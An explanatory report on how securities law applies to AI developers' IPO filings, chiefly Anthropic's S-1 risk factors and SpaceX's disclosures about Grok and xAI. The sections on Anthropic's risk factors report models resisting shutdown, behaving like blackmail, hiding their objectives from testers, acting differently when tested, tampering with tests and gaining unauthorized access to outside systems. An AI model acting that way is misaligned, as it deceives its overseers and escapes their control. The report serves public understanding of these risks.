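| Fault | None needed for the company; others can plead due diligence | Intent or, in most courts, extreme recklessness |
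| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the registered sale | People who bought or sold while the statement distorted the price |
| Latest date to sue | One year after discovery, and at most three years after the offering | Two years after discovery, and at most five years after the violation |

### Opinions, slogans and predictions

Many statements about AI safety are opinions. The Supreme Court considered how Section 11 applies to opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company that served nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that an honest opinion does not become an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it formed that opinion. For example, a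 company that says it believes its conduct is legal may mislead investors if it doesn't disclose that it never consulted a lawyer.

An AI developer might similarly write that it believes its latest model is unlikely to cause serious harm. A reasonable reader would assume the company had tested the model. If it had not, or if most of its testers had concluded the opposite, the statement could be misleading even if the executives sincerely believed it.

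One employee's dissent usually does not have to be disclosed, although the person's seniority and expertise matter. Hubinger is a senior expert on this subject, and also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Investors could read Hubinger's views before they bought shares, so it would be hard to argue that Anthropic had concealed them. An internal memo with the same content would be much more useful to someone suing the company. State of AI therefore probably overstated the problem when it suggested, before the filing, that this public contradiction might be Anthropic's worst legal exposure if the company played down the danger.

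Courts are more lenient about vague self-praise, which lawyers call puffery, because they usually assume that no reasonable investor relies on a sentence such as "safety is at the heart of what we do". Specific claims tell the public more but carry more legal risk. After an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010, a federal court let shareholders sue over the company's statements about safety, including its published accident rates, and the case settled for $265 million. An AI developer that promises to test every model for particular dangers before release has also made a claim that investors can check.

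The 1995 law shields listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts if they add meaningful warnings, but this "safe harbor" excludes initial public offerings. If Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it expected its safeguards to stop most misuse, the safe harbor would not cover that sentence, though it could cover the same sentence in a later annual report. Courts can still dismiss a claim over a forecast in an S-1 if specific warnings beside it made the uncertainty clear.

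### Risks that have already happened

A company can mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2018, Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing the fault would attract regulators' attention. Alphabet, Google's owner, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to proceed with a lawsuit over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

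The same court ruled similarly against Facebook in 2023. The company had warned in its annual report that outsiders might misuse its users' data when, according to the shareholders, it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had done so. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it that month without deciding the question, so the ruling stands.

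Not every court is as strict. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and nearby states, rejected a claim against Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, over food-safety problems at its suppliers in China. The court reasoned that investors read risk factors as warnings about the future, not as descriptions of the present.

Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so a federal court there would follow Ninth Circuit precedent. When Anthropic or another Californian developer warns that its models might deceive users or help hackers, its lawyers need to know whether the models have already done so. If there have been serious cases, the safest wording is that models "have done this and could do it again". These rulings also help outsiders read filings, because a change from "could" to "has" between two annual reports may be the first sign of an incident.

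### What the SEC has punished

The SEC can bring its own cases without having to show that any investor relied on a statement. For some violations, it needs to prove only negligence. Its 2022 settlement with Boeing shows that it can treat a false assurance about a product's safety as a securities violation.

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. According to the SEC, Boeing's review then found that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem, and the company began to redesign it. A month after the crash, Boeing announced that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

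An AI developer that publicly called a model safe while its own tests showed a serious unfixed fault would be in a similar position. The Boeing case also shows that securities law protects investors rather than the people a product harms. The SEC used the penalties to set up a fund to compensate investors, while the families of the people who died had to seek compensation in other proceedings.

The SEC's early cases on false claims about AI concerned what products could do rather than how safe they were. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, although most orders still needed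 human help. Presto paid no fine, partly because it had cooperated.

In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. According to the charges, he raised more than $42 million by describing the app as automated when contract workers were completing the purchases by hand. Nate was a private company, so private developers such as OpenAI can also face fraud charges over what they tell investors. A developer that exaggerated how reliably its safeguards block dangerous requests would invite much the same accusation that Presto faced.

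### SpaceX's limits on lawsuits

Shareholders can use these rights only if they can sue, and SpaceX has made that unusually difficult. Its bylaws ban class actions, in which many investors sue together, and make shareholders give up jury trials, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*. Deminor finances shareholder lawsuits for a share of the money recovered, so it has an interest in opposing such limits.

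The bylaws set out a process that few people would go through to recover a few thousand dollars. Each investor must first file alone in the Texas Business Court, a state court, even though federal law lets only federal courts hear claims under Rule 10b-5. An investor with such a claim would have to wait for a final ruling that the Texas court cannot hear it, and then take it to private arbitration. If more than three similar claims reach arbitration within three years, all but the first must wait.

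SpaceX can also use a Texas law to reserve derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf, for holders of at least 3% of its shares. That stake was worth about $53 billion at the offer price. In 2021, a Delaware court let shareholders pursue such a suit against Boeing's directors for failing to oversee airplane safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million. If SpaceX applies the 3% limit, almost nobody except Musk could bring a similar suit over xAI's models.

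The limits also affect people who own no shares, because a lawsuit can bring internal emails and test results into public court records, while arbitration is usually private. The heads of three large public pension funds complained to SpaceX that mandatory arbitration also stops courts from developing the law in public decisions. The SEC can still sue the company.

SpaceX's system may not survive a court challenge. In Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, lawyers called it novel and untested and were certain that someone would challenge it. They also warned that it could backfire by leaving the company with an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

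The SEC made such clauses easier to adopt in September 2025, when it announced that they would no longer hold up a company's registration. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and many lawyers read Section 115(c), which Delaware added to its law the same year, as guaranteeing shareholders access to at least one Delaware court. That would rule out a clause like SpaceX's. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (2026) argues that the section does not address arbitration, and that federal law would override any ban. The "Description of Capital Stock" section of a prospectus normally describes any limits on where shareholders can sue, so Anthropic's terms should appear there.

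Investors may take years to discover that a prospectus was misleading. Under Section 11, they can sue over SpaceX's prospectus until June 2029 at the latest, and over Anthropic's until November 2029.

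## What did Anthropic tell investors about safety?

In the risk factors of its S-1, Anthropic warned investors that its most capable models could help people make weapons, that its safeguards are incomplete, and that its tests may become worse at showing whether a model is safe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk factors at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing.

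The length of Anthropic's risk factors doesn't by itself show that its risks are unusual. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400 words for its own risk factors, and many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary problems, such as losing staff or relying on a few large customers. But Mills called Anthropic the first company in modern history to warn investors in such existential terms.

The text also changed several times. Reuters reviewed a draft in September. Anthropic published the S-1 on October 26 and filed amendments on November 2, 10 and 17. Some of its most important statements about safety appeared only in the amendments.

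### What Anthropic said about its models

The most quoted passage concerns human survival, and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives it in full. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said the danger would be greatest if people misused or weaponized such systems, or if the systems were copied or ran with little supervision.

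In that sentence Anthropic said that people are worried, but not whether it agrees with them. This matters because the *Omnicare* decision deals with a company's own opinions, while a statement that other people have concerns is accurate as long as they do.

Anthropic was more direct about how the harm might happen. It warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". One possible cause is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend. Another is a badly specified objective. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests might learn to tamper with them. Anthropic also named self-preserving behavior.

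Reports differ on whether Anthropic presented self-preservation by its models as a possibility or as a fact. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters article about the September draft, reports that the models "could" resist shutdown, conceal information or behave in a way "resembling blackmail". Mills, who read the October version, reports that AI models, including Anthropic's own, have already tried to resist being shut down and have shown behavior resembling blackmail. Anthropic may have strengthened the wording between the two versions, or the reporters may have paraphrased similar text differently. Such a change would matter because courts in California have let investors sue companies that described past events as possibilities.

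Anthropic told investors that its most capable models already "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expects future models to do the same. It also said that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". An investor who later claimed not to have known that the safeguards could fail would have a weak case. But "meaningful assistance" could mean anything from saving an expert a week of reading to guiding a beginner through the whole process.

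Anthropic described AI-assisted hacking as a current danger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that criminals have used AI to find weaknesses in software, write malicious code and avoid detection. Mills adds that Anthropic disclosed that four of its own models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

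Anthropic also warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would then depend largely on the company's own assets or on governments for compensation. Anthropic added that a serious accident with another developer's model could hurt its business by causing public anger and sweeping new rules. Its shareholders therefore have some financial interest in how safe its rivals' models are, although they have no say in it.

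### Tests that may become less reliable

Developers judge a model's safety largely by watching how it behaves in tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, and its developer may then release it based on a misleading result. In the September draft, Anthropic called models' possible awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training, which the company may discover only after release, when they have already caused a serious incident.

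Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It wrote that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" as a result. Mills reports that models working on their own could also produce more actions than human reviewers can check.

The problem extends to Anthropic's own work. According to the passages Nolan quotes, Claude models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. For example, a model that helps write the test for its successor could leave a gap in it. The successor could then pass, and staff might have no obvious reason to look again.

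These admissions are probably more informative to outsiders than the warning about extinction. Investors may be reassured by good results in the system cards Anthropic publishes for each major model, but the S-1 gives them a reason to discount those results, and to discount them more as the models improve.

### AI that improves AI

Anthropic warned that its models' abilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. It attributed this risk to the need to keep up with competitors and to its use of its own models to develop better ones. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, progress could keep accelerating, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

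Mowshowitz read the S-1 as putting recursive self-improvement at the core of Anthropic's business plan. By that reading, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors are therefore funding the pursuit of something the company also lists as a risk.

The amendments show how quickly the company's assessment changed. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a developer reaches it when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that two years of progress would take one.

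On November 2, a week after publishing the S-1, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" this definition (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On November 10, it wrote that it had determined that "we have met this threshold". The company based that decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. The registration took effect eight days later.

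One day before the second amendment, Anthropic published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic wrote there that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about one model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading. Still, someone who read only the system card would have missed the more alarming conclusion in the amendment.

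*Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives a longer translation of the November 2 text. According to this translation, Anthropic disclosed that it had been slow to notice that its research had sped up a great deal, and that this could happen again. It also wrote that it does not intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. It was considering a change to its safety framework to keep people in control of the process.

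As IT之家 notes, a skeptic could read all this as advertising, because a company that says its AI will soon speed up its own progress is also telling investors it may pull ahead of competitors. Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration is harder to explain as advertising, since it makes the company look less in control. Anthropic also took on some legal risk by making the prediction, because the safe harbor for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

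### Safety as a cost and a political risk

In the September draft, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and wrote that it must divide limited funds among safety, computing power and expensive staff. Anthropic also said that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, according to the Reuters article. It told investors that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It wrote that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the ...".

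That sentence does not fit easily with the essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the same month in favor of slowing the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic released a new Opus model 10 days after the essay. The two positions are compatible if Amodei wants all developers to slow down together, which is what Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1. In his reading, the filing commits Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company but not to slowing down alone.

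Anthropic also wrote that it believes the market will reward AI systems that are reliable, trustworthy and secure. Businesses may prefer a supplier that takes fewer risks. But much of the harm described in the S-1 would fall on people who are not Anthropic's customers, and customers have little reason to pay extra to protect them.

The clearest example of Anthropic losing business over safety is its dispute with the Pentagon. Nolan recounts that the company refused to allow the government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a security risk. Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the court case over the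 designation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic also warned investors that its views on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The government might investigate the company, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse than others when awarding contracts or deciding on visas for its staff. Anthropic did not name Trump, and it told investors that it expects to continue its political advocacy.

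### Missing numbers and conditions

Anthropic described many dangers without saying how likely they are. Mills and Ortutay report no probabilities from the filing, and neither does the Reuters article on the September draft. Without a rough range of probabilities, an investor cannot calculate an expected loss.

The passages these reporters quote describe test results without giving scores. Investors learn that models have shown abilities relevant to weapons, but not how a model compared with an expert, how often it refused to help, or how many attempts it took to get around a safeguard. Anthropic publishes some results of this kind in its system cards.

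The conditions under which Anthropic would halt training or withdraw a model are also hard to find. The statement that Claude will not build frontier models without human oversight limits how Anthropic will develop AI, but it does not specify what result would make the company do either. Rijo describes the threshold for AI-accelerated progress as a trigger for extra safety rules. Those rules are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic can revise and was already considering revising. An investor who wants to know what happens when the threshold is crossed has to read the policy and keep checking it for changes.

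Reuters found no figure for safety spending in the September draft, but Anthropic had said earlier that month that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That figure covers only one week and leaves out salaries. It also leaves out the computing power used to serve customers, so safety's share of all the company's computing would normally be smaller.

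### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and an investor can own a large part of the company without having much control over it. The table is based on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share in profits |
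| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, with no vote on general matters | No |
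| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created the Trust's special share after an early funding round, and the Trust's power to choose directors grew in stages. The Trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Lichtenberg wrote in October. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

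Anthropic says the Trust is meant to include expertise in AI safety, but none of Lichtenberg's short biographies of the trustees mentions work in that field. Mowshowitz concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. That may be enough for choosing capable directors, but it is less reassuring if the trustees must one day decide whether those directors have misjudged a technical danger.

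The founders' special share is newer. Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would have extra votes for the first time, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. New share sales cannot dilute the special share. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic gave 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, to its own Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The seven founders therefore own about 10% of Anthropic between them, but they hold a majority of the votes on most matters. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and they could give away even more without losing that majority.

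If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes support a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes also count in favor, and the proposal passes. Public shareholders therefore decide only when the founders are deadlocked. The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Trust's share has no such end date, so the Trust could still choose most of the board after the founders have left.

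### Who could overrule a safety decision

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model that the safety staff consider dangerous. In a Delaware company, the board oversees the managers and can dismiss the chief executive, so a majority of the directors could stop the release. The Trust elects that majority and can replace directors who refuse to act, but it cannot order the company to hold the model back. Replacing directors takes time, and the managers could release the model before the new directors took their seats.

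The founders have several ways to influence the same decision. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. The founders' special share also lets them elect the directors the Trust does not choose. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic wrote only that employees vote on "certain limited matters". If Mowshowitz is right, the employees would be an important check on the founders, but many hold shares or options whose value could depend on the release.

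Public shareholders could neither block nor force a model's release. Anthropic told them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". It also warned, according to Law360, that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. If the board held back a profitable model for a year on safety grounds, investors who objected could sell their shares but could not vote the directors out. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that this structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but also leaves safety decisions to a small group.

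Some investors may have influence without votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to help finance it, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock on November 20. That is less than 0.1% of the company at the offer price. Broadcom probably has much more influence as a supplier and possible lender than as a shareholder, because Anthropic needs computing power to train and sell its models.

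As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has the legal purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Unlike this purpose, Google's motto "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in its 2004 prospectus, had no legal force. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the advantage of Anthropic's legal structure by comparing the company with Twitter. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors' duties to shareholders left them little choice but to sell, even if they distrusted Musk. The directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other interests.

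But experts quoted in the same article said Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Directors could argue that holding back a model serves humanity, or that releasing it does because a less careful rival would otherwise lead. Outsiders could not ask a court to decide between these arguments, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the duty to balance interests. At a listed company, those shareholders must own at least 2% of the company or about $2 million in shares, whichever is less.

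### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Anthropic's leaders and staff have spoken much more bluntly outside the filing. According to Ortutay, Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that takes over the whole internet. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within the decade also dates from September. Investors could not tell from the S-1's reference to concerns "within our organization" that the chief executive was among those concerned, or how high the estimates were.

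On November 24, five days after trading began, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. Investors would not learn from general warnings about misaligned models that a particular unreleased model worries many of the people working on it. If Anthropic's executives knew of such fears before November 18, investors might one day ask whether the company should have disclosed them in the S-1.

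Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of downplaying the danger "quite a lot". Mowshowitz says the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering difficulties, and wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, a willingness that might have worried investors.

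Mills reached nearly the opposite conclusion and called the S-1 "unusually candid". The best evidence for this view is Anthropic's specific admissions that its safeguards have failed, that its models could help people seeking weapons, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. The company also strengthened its statement about AI-accelerated progress twice in the weeks before the sale. Lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk because a warning can protect them in court. That may explain the section's length, but a company seeking only legal protection could have described many of these problems more vaguely.

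Mowshowitz's criticism is strongest on extinction, where the estimates of Anthropic's own leaders are far more alarming than the S-1. It is weaker on misalignment, because Anthropic did tell investors, though perhaps dryly, that the models it sells are getting better at hiding their objectives from the people who test them.

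## What have the other listed developers disclosed?

Anthropic sells AI and little else, so it had to explain the risks of AI at length. The other listed American developers belong to companies with other large businesses, and those companies have told investors much less about what their models might do. SpaceX gave roughly two of its 38 pages of risk factors to harm from its AI products. The most specific passages concern sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Regulators were already investigating those images.

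### SpaceX's warnings about Grok

SpaceX warned investors about two optional modes of Grok in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 3. Gizmodo explains that "Spicy" mode can generate sexual images and videos, and "Unhinged" mode gives the chatbot a combative personality. SpaceX wrote that the modes give users more flexibility but bring "heightened risks", including misinformation, abusive content and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

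The word "potential" understates the problem, because Grok had already generated sexualized images of women and minors without their consent in January 2026, according to dev.ua. SpaceX did disclose in the next paragraph that authorities in the United States and abroad were investigating such allegations, and that it faced proposed class actions over them. In another passage quoted by dev.ua, it said it was a defendant in "numerous lawsuits" over Grok's image features. Someone who read only the paragraph on the two modes, and not the whole filing, could still think the problem was hypothetical.

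SpaceX also opened its risk factors with a disclaimer that past events appear there only as examples, and that the text does not represent whether a given risk has already occurred. This looks like a response to the court rulings that let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook over warnings about things that had already happened. A court might not excuse a specific half-truth because of a general disclaimer. But the disclaimer makes the filing less useful to outsiders, who cannot infer from the word "may" that a risk has not yet occurred.

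SpaceX was more direct about its access to foreign markets, writing that regulators' sanctions could include "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quoted the same words in April, before the S-1 was public, so SpaceX kept them through the SEC's review. SpaceX did not name the markets in that sentence, but Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok in January.

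The Star noted that it was unclear whether regulators could shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI. An example elsewhere in the risk factors suggests that the whole company could suffer. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, because of alleged violations by the social network X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. A government angry about Grok might likewise put pressure on Starlink, which makes most of SpaceX's profit, so SpaceX has a financial reason beyond Grok's own sales to care about Grok's conduct.

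SpaceX named two other inquiries. In February 2026, Ireland's data protection regulator began examining whether Grok's use of personal data, including children's, breaks European privacy law. The US Federal Trade Commission was asking several companies how they test the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. SpaceX also warned investors that new AI laws could force it to restrict or remove its "less constrained modes".

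By December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in litigation, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualized images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The sum also covers other disputes, so it does not show how much the company expected the images to cost. It is far below the threshold at which the rule on legal proceedings requires a company to describe a damages claim, which for SpaceX was about $3 billion, based on its $29.7 billion of current assets in March 2026.

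*SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, classifies the matter as an incident partly because of what SpaceX told investors in its filing. According to the entry, SpaceX stated that the modes "have caused or could cause" harm. That overstates the disclosure, since SpaceX described risks and allegations but did not accept that Grok had harmed anyone.

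### More detail on rockets than on models

SpaceX told investors that it devotes "significant resources" to developing, testing and maintaining its AI, but may not find every fault in advance. Its main risk factor on harmful outputs includes no test results and no conditions for withholding a model. It covers false answers, phishing, cyberattacks and threats to people's mental well-being, but not help with weapons, which Anthropic said its models can already provide. SpaceX included "AI deception" without explanation in a long list of risks, alongside defamation and export controls. It also listed model weights among the valuable intellectual property that hackers might steal, without describing what a thief could do with the model.

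The disclosure is this brief even though AI is a major part of SpaceX's business. AI accounted for $12.7 billion of the company's $20.7 billion of capital spending in 2025, more than rockets and satellites combined. The AI business also had an operating loss of $6.4 billion that year, more than the $4.4 billion that the satellite business earned.

SpaceX was much more specific about the safety of its rockets. It disclosed that several test flights of Starship, its largest rocket, including the 12th, had led to formal mishap findings by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). After each finding, the company had to investigate, and Starship could not fly again until the FAA was satisfied about public safety. SpaceX also said that under current rules, Starship needs a waiver to return to its launch site.

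Regulation probably explains much of the difference. The FAA licenses launches, so a failed flight produces an official finding and a delay that costs money, and investors need to know about both. No US agency licenses new versions of Grok, so xAI can release one even if it fails a test for dangerous abilities, and there may be no delay to report.

Investors also learned that xAI's management was unsettled. SpaceX had acquired xAI only in February 2026 and was still giving it the leadership, controls and procedures of a larger company, and it wrote that "many of these steps are not yet complete". This warning about finances and management also bears on safety, because a company needs working procedures to get bad test results from engineers to the people who decide on a release.

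### The engineer's lawsuit

On June 9, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court. Kim claims that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He had joined xAI in 2024 and was soon promoted to a leading position. His complaint alleges that xAI's failure to put safety first "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law, in ways ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

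Kim says his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions to do proper safety testing and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. He does not blame Musk directly. According to the complaint, Ba fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to brief xAI's leaders on AI safety. Neither company immediately commented. These are one side's allegations, and Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI.

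凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that Kim presents himself as a whistleblower. He accuses xAI of possibly violating laws on the internet, consumer protection, unfair business practices, and weapons and explosives. The complaint cites hateful posts in which Grok compared itself to Hitler as proof that his concerns were justified. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* also lists discriminatory bias among the problems he says he raised.

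SpaceX filed its first two amendments on June 1 and June 3, too early to mention the suit. The second includes the word "whistleblower" only in a general list of the kinds of lawsuit the company has faced or might face. SpaceX set its offering price on June 11, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), so it had about two days to decide whether investors needed to know about Kim's claims before they bought.

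SpaceX probably had no duty to describe the suit under the rule on legal proceedings. Kim asks for an unspecified amount, but one employee's damages would be far below the $3 billion threshold. The allegations could matter more to investors than the money. If a senior manager did overrule the chief executive's instructions on safety testing, SpaceX's statement about the resources it puts into testing would look incomplete. An investor suing on that basis would have to prove that the allegation was true and material, and get past SpaceX's limits on shareholder lawsuits.

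Kim's account of who asked for tests, who refused and when is much more detailed than the prospectus's description of how SpaceX manages AI safety. The account became public through California employment law rather than securities law. Ba had left xAI in February, but SpaceX did not discuss the departures of xAI's co-founders in its S-1, as SOC Investment Group complained.

### Calls for a delay

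Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the offering until it had taken steps to protect investors and the market. Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks* reports that she saw "troubling gaps" in the company's books and called the risk "unique and precedent-setting". According to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*, SOC also warned potential buyers about price, transparency and governance.

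These objections were mainly about protecting investors. The SEC does not judge whether a company's products are safe, so a critic who wants it to act on AI safety has to show that the company misinformed investors.

SpaceX reported in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) that the offering went ahead on schedule. Musk was due to hold about 82% of the votes afterwards, so the other shareholders cannot force a change in how xAI tests its models.

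### A rival's business in SpaceX's filing

A listed company sometimes has to disclose facts about businesses that are still private. SpaceX told investors that it earns money from spare computing capacity through agreements with Anthropic, an xAI competitor that was still private at the time. SpaceX also warned that some of its computing customers "may not be cash flow positive" and rely on outside money to pay their bills, but it did not name them.

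Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, similarly reported in October 2025 that its share of OpenAI's losses had cut its profit for one quarter by $3.1 billion. This let analysts estimate OpenAI's losses, even though OpenAI publishes no accounts. Such facts become public only because they matter to the listed partner's finances. A private developer's safety problems would rarely matter enough to those finances to be disclosed, unless they threatened the developer's ability to pay.

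### Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

The older technology companies began warning about AI years before chatbots became popular. Microsoft told investors in its annual report for the year to June 2018 that AI could be flawed or biased, and Alphabet warned a few months later that AI products could raise new ethical and legal problems. Both companies have since expanded these warnings.

Their warnings differ in emphasis. Microsoft has cautioned that poor development practices, its own or other companies', could harm individuals, customers or society, although this warning appears under a heading about damage to Microsoft. Alphabet has listed AI among the new technologies it invests heavily in, and has warned of harmful content, inaccuracy and discrimination. Meta has stressed that its investment in AI may not pay off. Because it has given away the weights of many of its models, it has also warned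 that it may have no control over what others do with them.

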